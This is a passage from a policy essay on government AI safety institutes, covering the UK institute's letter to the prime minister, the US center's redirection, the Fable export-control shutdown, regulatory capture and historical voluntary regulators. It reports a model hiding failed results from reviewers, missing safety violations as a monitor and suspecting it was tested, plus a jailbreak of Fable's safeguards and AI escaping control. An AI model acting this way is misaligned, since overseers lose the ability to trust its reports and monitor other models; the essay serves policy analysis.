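The institute used that channel at the end of November, when de Zoete and its research director, Nate Burnikell, signed a four-page letter to Burnham. It is on the institute's website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for more capable systems.

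They then described AI's growing role in building its successors. Anthropic reported that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting pay in shares. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement, they wrote, "has come a lot closer in recent months". If AI systems take over more of this work while people become less able to monitor them, mistakes could more easily pass unnoticed from one generation of models to the next.

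The letter also drew on the institute's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. The higher miss rate is troubling because developers hope to use AI to supervise other AI, and a supervisor should do better with more information. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was being tested.

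De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, "with potentially significant consequences for harm". They said they believed this but were still "highly uncertain". That uncertainty is appropriate, because the tests and the companies' figures are evidence only about current models and how the companies work now. Neither can show how quickly a more automated research process would advance, or whether safety techniques would improve along with it.

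The letter was frank advice. It included unflattering results about a named company's product, which a body afraid of losing access might have left out. Its broader message was less risky, because some developers were already saying similar things. In September, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier".

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and quoted it to a parliamentary committee that day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. A government is unlikely to design all that in a day. But his office said that his calls to the heads of AI companies and his recent conversations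 with the institute had informed his view, so the letter probably put in writing what the institute's staff had already told him.

The public saw the warning because the prime minister wanted it published. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had set up outside the executive, once refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw a paper. An institute inside a department would find it much harder to publish a letter that the prime minister wanted kept private.

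Burnham asked the developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also offered its expertise to other governments. The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. None of the measures he announced would require a developer to give the institute a model.

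## Stalling and redirection: the US institute and its smaller counterparts

The British institute has kept its purpose and expanded under both Conservative and Labour governments. Its American counterpart, which the Biden administration founded in the same month, has had three names and a new mission. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

### How a body without powers stalls

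When a licensing agency slows down, companies complain because they cannot sell their products until it processes their applications. A body that only advises or tests can slow down without inconveniencing anyone, because nobody has to use its work. Officials may therefore not notice what they are missing until an emergency, when it is too late to rebuild.

A government that wants such a body to do less rarely needs to close it. If the body has no statute, the president or minister in charge can change its purpose with an announcement. A statute would force the government to ask the legislature first, but it wouldn't guarantee funding. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funds, and never repealed the law that created it.

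Yearly budgets damage an agency more slowly. Managers who don't know next year's budget can't promise specialists lasting jobs, and AI specialists can usually earn more at the companies they would be testing. Losing founding staff especially harms a testing body because they wrote the tests and know whom to call at each developer. Their replacements have to learn the tests and the contacts while the models keep changing. A new government with other priorities can cause all of this through neglect, by leaving senior posts empty and requesting a small budget.

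### A change of government

The US AI Safety Institute had a promising first year. It opened inside NIST in November 2023 under an executive order from President Biden, and by August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test major new models before release. Its consortium of outside organisations grew to more than 290 members, according to a comparison of national institutes on the blog hey.paris. In November 2024 the institute launched a taskforce on AI's risks to national security.

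Congress had passed no law to protect any of this. President Trump revoked Biden's AI directives within a week of returning to office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards.

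One cabinet member could change the institute's mission without asking Congress. Hey.paris is right to blame this "executive discretion", but it overstates the result when it says the institute "collapsed". The center went on testing models, and three more developers signed testing agreements with the government in May 2026. The change of purpose redirected the center, which did not go quiet until later.

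Its publications changed too. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also tested OpenAI's o1 together. The center's public evaluations in 2026 included two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. That choice suited a mission of competing with other countries, but the center may also have chosen them for convenience, because testing open-weight models requires no agreement with the developer.

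In August 2026, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A lack of access hardly explains the halt, since at least five leading developers had agreed to government testing by then. Confidentiality terms might partly explain it, although the earlier agreements had not stopped the institute from publishing in 2024.

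### An order and a bill

The center got a new director in April 2026, but the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

Even so, the center's prospects seemed to improve that summer. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release, S&P Global (2026) reported. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early.

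The threshold that determines which models the scheme covers is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the government has set it sensibly. The center was also only one of many offices involved. While the government was developing this policy, Anthropic dealt with the Commerce Department, which houses the center, as well as two White House offices, the Treasury and several national security agencies.

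On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. That is double the center's current budget but only about a quarter of the British institute's. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on hiring "critical technical experts". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want a dispute over the amount to delay the bill.

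A statute would make it harder for one cabinet member to change the center's mission. But the center would still depend on a yearly budget, because an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to vote for the money separately. There is no sign of further action on the bill since June. Like the bill for a new congressional technology office, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

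Obernolte is also drafting a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give the center a legal basis and limit many state AI laws, tying a measure with unanimous committee support to a much more contentious one.

### The Fable order

By the time the committee voted, the government had used a far stronger power against Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for cyber defence.

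Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. But on the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat it did not describe. A formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reported that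 Trump had personally approved the decision.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department did this through its power over exports. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

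The regulation fits the order badly, because the order covered foreigners from every country and the letter did not say what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. More fundamentally, using Fable may not be an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can legally count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's parameters or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

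The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the rules treat ordinary software differently. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving a foreigner that version does not count as this kind of export. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

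Congress had never passed a law for stopping dangerous AI models, but the government found a way to stop one within a day. People who want to build expertise early want it ready for moments like this, when officials suddenly decide to act and need someone to tell them whether the danger is real.

### Whether the center's work informed the decision

Officials needed to know whether Amazon's method let attackers do anything they could not already do. A testing body could have helped by trying the same requests on other models. Anthropic later did this and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had worked with known flaws and with code they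 had deliberately made vulnerable. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and had chosen to show Moussouris the report.

A senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the weakness or pause access. If that is true, better technical advice might not have changed the decision.

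The public record does not show whether the center examined Amazon's report before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was a job for another part of the department and named the center. His answer implies that the center was involved, but S&P Global's account of the hearing does not quote him saying that it had assessed Amazon's method. He said the order had not gone through interagency review because the law did not require it.

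The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had asked security experts to check Amazon's claims first, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Those experts may or may not have included the center's staff. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, enough time for people who knew Anthropic's models to give a quick opinion but probably not for a thorough comparison.

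According to Anthropic, the center tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company did not say when the center reached that view of the originals. If it was before 12 June, officials either did not ask for the center's view or decided that Amazon's report outweighed it. If it was later, they acted before their own testers had finished. The center may also have considered the safeguards strong in general but still seen a real danger in Amazon's method. Without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can tell which happened.

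There is better evidence that the center's work helped end the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The center tested the filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use.

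So the government used the expertise it had built early, but most clearly after it had already acted. The expertise still had some value then, because without testers who knew the company's safeguards, officials might have taken much longer than 18 days to satisfy themselves that Fable could return. But having a testing body did not ensure that anyone would publish the technical case for shutting Fable down.

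The testers also had no agreed standard to apply, a problem that more expertise would not have solved. Anthropic pointed out that companies and governments have no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard. The center could have started that work before the crisis, since it required no power over companies.

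### What the order did to voluntary testing

Developers now have a stronger reason to cooperate with the government. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution, and that companies now know it could use them on anyone who bypasses the June order's voluntary process. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised government evaluators more early access to its models and safeguards, plus staff and computing power for their tests. The center may get more access to models because another office in its department made a threat. But Anthropic made its promise to "designated government partners", so other agencies could do much of the testing.

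Cooperation based on this kind of threat has drawbacks. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A company that cannot predict what will prompt such a letter may cooperate out of caution, but it has no known standard to plan a release around. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' flagship products with little notice.

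RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in published law. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The US center has no such powers, but after June developers may be almost as wary of it, since its findings could lead to another letter.

The center gained little visible authority from the episode. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, although the center would be an obvious choice.

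Instead, the center got another new name. Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The House bill would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

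The task force in that headline coordinates AI policy across the government. The center's ties to the White House are less formal. ABC News reported that some people think the recent request for the center's officials to report to a White House office could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because the White House made the Fable decision, and a testing body is more likely to influence such decisions if the people making them know its staff. But an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked the center to change or withhold a finding. A later president could also end the arrangement as easily as Trump ended Biden's.

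### Smaller institutes and the network

Australia founded its institute after these problems had become visible. Its government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million and a plan to begin work in early 2026. Britain had started with £100 million. The Australian institute is small, but its job advertisements covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, manipulation of information and wider risks to society.

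Australia also has no frontier developers. hey.paris argues that an institute in that position may end up testing models only after their worldwide release, which is "less prevention than documentation". It suggests a narrower task, such as checking how well AI systems used in Australian public services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local regulations. This seems sensible, because larger institutes are unlikely to run those tests. A government that buys AI systems can also require access for testers in the contract, much as NIH attached safety rules to its grants.

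The institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have a similar difficulty, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Starting early has not necessarily helped. Japan's institute was the third in the world, but Britain's was the only one outside the United States to receive Mythos.

An international network is supposed to give small institutes more influence by letting them share methods and results. Governments launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its ten members include all five of these countries but not India. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". According to hey.paris, the change was probably meant to keep the Americans involved.

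In February 2026 the network published a statement of the areas where its members agree. Such agreement can save a small institute from developing every method itself, and several members already share the British institute's Inspect software. But members do not have to act on one another's findings, and sharing methods does not give them access to models.

The Fable order showed how vulnerable this leaves them. The licence requirement applied to American allies as well as adversaries. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable in June, while every institute in the network except the American one would have needed a licence to test it.

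## Capture when there are no rules to bend

In 2025, a cabinet member gave the American institute a new mission just by announcing it. Companies cannot give orders to a public body, so if they divert one from its purpose, they do it less openly, through access, jobs or persuasion. People can easily suspect this kind of capture, but it is hard to prove.

### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler. His paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules then operate mainly for its benefit. Even the most powerful citizens lack the state's power to coerce, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, and fixed prices. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and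 Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this is too easy. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

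Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter test with three parts. Anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, not just that it had a motive to, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, comes closest to meeting this standard, but they find that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the policy is elusive.

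The two approaches can give different answers. The looser DNA guidelines of 1978 benefited the scientists who wanted them, which Stigler's approach would treat as a possible sign of capture. But the guidelines also fitted the evidence of low risk, so they do not meet the second part of the stricter test for capture.

Carpenter and Moss add two distinctions that matter for AI. Capture is weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation removed or completely replaced. An industry can also use its influence to weaken rules instead of obtaining rules that favor it, which they call corrosive capture.

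Carpenter and Moss accept that their test for capture may miss real cases because it demands proof of intent. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of their book, notes that the test sets a high barrier.

### Little to sell, much to ask for

By Stigler's reasoning, an AI institute is hardly worth capturing because it cannot ban a competitor's model, fix prices or hand out subsidies. Capture becomes more worthwhile when officials use stronger powers. Since the Fable order, any developer can see that it might benefit from warning the government about a rival.

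Groups other than technology companies may also be interested in such power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups would also gain little from capturing an institute without enforcement power.

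But such an institute depends heavily on the companies it tests. A company annoyed by a licensing agency will still send it the next application, but may not give a testing institute its next model. In some theories of capture, officials want to serve the public but fear political or legal retaliation from the industry. A developer can retaliate against a testing institute just by replying slowly.

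*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms control most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies for advice, and the companies have an interest in the answer. An institute with its own specialists is a partial remedy, because ministers can ask them what a test result means, but the specialists still need the company to supply the model.

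### How companies influence AI policy

The most useful study of these pressures, from early 2024, is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

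| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would make the US lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing little about training data |
| Status | 7 | Portraying critics outside the industry as outdated |
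| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all, which looks more like corrosive capture than the kind Stigler described. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and one of those said the idea did not apply when training a model could cost billions of dollars.

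The counts show which channels well-informed people had noticed, but not how often a channel changed a decision. The list may also have prompted some answers. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the institutes had barely started work, and were mostly about legislation. They are better evidence of the pressures around an institute than of how its staff respond to them.

Later research has found many more examples without resolving that problem. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 articles published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases of these patterns. The most common cases involved claims such as "regulation stifles innovation", or companies that broke existing laws or interpreted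 them contentiously. A company can do either without changing what any public body does, so the total is not a count of captured decisions.

### Access and silence

Testers may become cautious because they will need the developer's help again in a few months. This danger is harder to notice than open displeasure, such as a developer withholding a model.

Testing is only part of what the British government wants from these companies. Its February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers research with the institute, using Anthropic's Claude model to improve public services, and helping British startups. The technology department, which houses the institute, therefore has other reasons to stay on good terms with a company whose products the institute tests. This is a conflict of interest, though it is not evidence that anyone has acted on it.

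Some monitoring avoids the problem because it does not need a developer's cooperation. Bollinger and colleagues suggest collecting conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly, watching for unexpected connections to outside computers, and comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. They consider steady funding from outside the industry the single most valuable step. But they acknowledge that companies hold many of the most revealing records, so this monitoring would supplement access to models, not replace it.

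An agency's silence is harder to detect than a refusal. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses the economist Leaver's theory that officials who worry about their careers distort decisions to avoid public criticism. An AI institute faces this risk because a developer knows about an unwelcome finding and can complain, while the people who would benefit from a warning do not know there is anything to publish.

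The stricter test works least well when an institute censors itself. Suppose its managers soften a report because they expect a developer to dislike it, although nobody at the company has asked them to. The public loses just as much as if the company had demanded the change, but Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, because the company did nothing. Such self-censorship may be more likely than deliberate pressure at a body that depends on consent, so an institute that does not meet their test for capture is not necessarily impartial.

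### Staff moves and Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

Few people have the skills to test AI, and many of them have worked for the leading developers. Paul Christiano, who became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving joined the British institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People also leave the institutes for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

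Hiring from industry can make a government more independent. *Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to show that an interest group can lose influence when one of its people takes a government job. The model centres on the capacity to develop policy, which matters here because an institute that employs people who know how a frontier AI model works has less need to accept the company's explanation.

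Departures are more worrying, since an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious this already was. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible leaders in the field had ties to industry or would seek a job there later. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Companies that want to pass safety tests may be just as eager to hire the people who design them.

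The most prominent move was by Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who had launched the British institute. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted jobs for former ministers, considered his plan to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He said he would advise its leaders on economic and geopolitical trends and give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions as prime minister. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and he had never met the company alone, though he had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a group discussion in May 2023.

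ACOBA still thought it reasonable to worry that the appointment could appear to give Anthropic unfair access and influence, especially while governments were debating how to regulate AI. It told Sunak not to lobby the British government for the company, initiate contact with the government on its behalf or advise on government contracts. Those restrictions lasted two years from his last day in office, so they ended in July 2026, two months before the dispute over American models. The ban on using confidential government information had no time limit.

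The appointment does not meet the stricter test. Sunak had been out of office for 14 months and could no longer direct the institute, and there is no evidence that its work shifted in Anthropic's favour because of him. The appointment could also have a less direct effect, because ministers and officials still in their posts may now see AI companies as future employers. ACOBA's judgment about Sunak's past decisions cannot rule that out.

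### Borrowed ideas of what counts as a risk

Officials may also come to see a technology as the industry does, perhaps without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. A British expert told Wei and colleagues that in workshops with policymakers, companies present certain AI harms as the most important. Another interviewee thought the focus on text and image generation had drawn attention away from police, military and surveillance uses.

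Companies can also influence how testers measure a risk once everyone has agreed to study it. The scale for judging jailbreaks that Anthropic proposed after the Fable order may well be good, since the companies drafting it know the subject well. But if government testers adopt it without doing their own analysis, the developers will have decided what counts as a serious flaw in their own products.

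Agreement between an institute and a company is weak evidence of capture because both may be right. The institutes' focus on weapons and cyberattacks could also have come from government, because the security officials who advised the British institute worry about those dangers whatever AI companies tell them. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket, an online publication, recommends finding out what information regulators receive and which parts of it they believe. That would be a better way to investigate the institutes than comparing their lists of risks with the companies'.

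### Olney's advice to a railway president

A weak public body can be useful to an industry even if its staff are honest. The classic statement of this idea is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote on 28 December 1892 to Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission five years earlier to supervise the railways. The law required reasonable rates but did not let the government set them, and the courts had since limited the commission's functions further.

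Olney advised Perkins not to seek the law's repeal, because the commission satisfied the public even though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged, serve as "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people", and protect the companies from hostile laws.

Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter, and no direct evidence of what the commissioners did.

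One part of the prediction soon failed. The weak commission may have delayed stronger powers, but it did not prevent them. In 1903 Congress authorised heavy fines for railways that gave rebates to shippers, and in 1906 it let the commission set maximum rates and inspect the companies' financial records. Public pressure for tighter regulation led to the 1906 law, according to the policy magazine Regulation (2015). Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* recounts that by 1910 the eastern railways were petitioning the commission to let them raise freight rates by 10%.

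Olney's prediction that the commission would grow friendlier with age has more support, though the evidence comes from another industry. From 1935 the commission also licensed interstate trucking companies. Stigler found that the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew greatly, even though the commission received more than 5,000 applications for new licences a year by the late 1960s. This pattern suited the companies that already had licences, and it fits Stigler's view that a regulator is most valuable to an industry once it can keep competitors out, though it does not prove that those companies caused it.

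The modern version of Olney's argument is the claim that Britain does not need an AI regulator because it already has an institute. Showing this kind of capture would require evidence that companies used the claim to oppose a law and that legislators dropped or weakened the law as a result. The institute's staff need not have done anything wrong. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, so their public statements alone would not settle the question.

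### Applying the test to the institutes

The first part of the test, a standard for the public interest, is difficult to apply. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purpose that legislators wrote into law, but the British and American institutes have no statutes of their own. The best substitute is their founding mission. Ministers can change a mission whenever they like, so an institute that departs from it may be following the government's new direction rather than serving industry.

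The British institute's published findings are evidence against capture. It has reported jailbreaks, and its November 2026 letter gave unflattering results for a named OpenAI model. In May 2024 it had not named the one frontier model it had tested before release. It has therefore become more willing to embarrass a developer with age, the reverse of what Olney expected of the railway commission. But the prime minister chose to publish the letter, and outsiders cannot compare what the institute publishes with what it leaves out.

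The American center's record is more ambiguous. It published evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 and then stopped publishing. A desire to keep the goodwill of American companies could explain this pattern, but so could a government instruction to compete with China. No public evidence shows that a company asked the center to stop, so the third part of the test is not met.

Neither institute therefore meets the stricter test on the public evidence, and the case against capture is better in Britain. These records would allow a firmer answer:

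| Route | Useful record | What would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Dated requests for models, with developers' replies | Delays after critical findings, then milder reports |
| Silence | Draft reports, companies' comments and published versions | Cuts that a company requested and security does not explain |
| Staff moves | Each tester's previous and next employers, and the models they tested | Gentler treatment of a past or future employer |
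| Borrowed ideas | Minutes of decisions about what to test | Topics dropped after companies objected |
| Proof of oversight | Companies' private submissions to ministers | Ministers dropping a law after companies cited the institute |

The draft reports would be the most revealing, because they would show what the testers wanted to publish before anyone objected. But they would contain details that could help an attacker, so the institutes could not put them online. An auditor or a few legislators with security clearance could privately compare the drafts with the published versions. These reviewers would also need to interview the testers, because a finding that someone left out of the first draft would not appear in either version.

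## Voluntary and advisory bodies that became regulators

Olney had recommended the weak commission to the railways, but in 1906, 19 years after founding it, Congress turned it into a regulator with real power over rates.

A regulator that develops from an earlier body can save years of preparation. Staff who have already inspected clinics or tested models know which answers to doubt. They have forms that collect useful information and that companies know how to fill in. They can also check old case files to see whether a company has had problems before.

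Trust is harder to transfer to a regulator, because companies have reason to be less frank once the same officials can fine them. The regulator can demand documents instead, but it has to know what to ask for.

### Voluntary licences for fertility clinics

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider IVF and research on human embryos. Two years later the committee recommended a statutory authority to license both, but Parliament did not create one until 1990. In March 1985 the Medical Research Council, which distributes government money for research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded their own Voluntary Licensing Authority as an interim measure, according to AIM25, a catalogue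 of archives in the London area.

The threat of a ban gave them an urgent reason to act. Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here* recounts that they were already setting up the authority when the MP Enoch Powell proposed outlawing all embryo research. Under his bill, doctors would also have needed a minister's permission to fertilise an egg outside the body. The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, in February 1985, but never became law.

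The authority set guidelines, visited clinics and laboratories, and licensed those it found acceptable. Its licences had no legal force, so a clinic could ignore the authority and go on treating patients. The most the authority could do was refuse or withdraw its approval and tell others.

That could still hurt researchers, who wanted MRC grants, and doctors, who had reason to care what their own college thought of them. A private clinic funded by patients' fees had less to lose, as did the American companies that did recombinant DNA work without NIH money.

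The authority was also tiny. It cost £82,000 in its first year (Hansard's *HC Deb 28 April 1986 vol 96 c283W* (1986)), so its budget cannot have paid for many inspectors. Ministers kept their distance from it. When an MP asked about its first annual report, a health minister replied that his department had "noted with interest" the report's contents (Hansard's *HC Deb 28 April 1986 vol 96 c276W* (1986)).

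The MRC paid for research that the authority was reviewing, and the college represented many of the doctors. NIH had a similar conflict of interest over recombinant DNA. In Britain, however, Warnock's committee had already set out what a statutory regulator should do, which gave outsiders a standard for judging the voluntary one.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the regulator that Warnock had wanted, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA's *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment* describes the voluntary body as responsible until legislation passed. The HFEA took over that body's licensing and inspection, which were now backed by law.

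A clinic now needs a licence to operate. *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* explains that the HFEA inspects a clinic before licensing it and returns for scheduled and unannounced visits. Inspectors check patients' records and interview patients, and a clinic can lose its licence after a bad report. The Act also provided for fines and up to ten years in prison for various violations, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

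Case records seem to have been a smaller part of what HFEA inherited. Its data on all fertility treatments begin on 1 August 1991, as *Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink* notes, so they do not cover the voluntary years. Clinics must report every treatment and its result in a form that HFEA specifies, so the results can be compared. A voluntary body could not count on complete figures, because the clinics that most needed watching could withhold theirs. Habits of inspection probably passed on more easily, since many clinics had been receiving visitors and following guidelines for years before the law required it.

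### The Bureau of Corporations and Standard Oil

Congress created the US Bureau of Corporations in February 1903 to investigate large companies. Its commissioner had the legal power, which the British licensing authority lacked, to compel companies to produce witnesses and documents, but he could not order them to change anything. His findings went to the president, who decided how much to publish. Theodore Roosevelt told Congress in 1904 that the bureau would work by "co-operation, not antagonism", as quoted in JD Supra's *Why was the office of commissioner*.

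Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, tested that policy. In February 1905 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for an investigation of the oil industry. The bureau went further than the House had asked, as Roosevelt told Congress in his *Special Message on the Oil Industry*.

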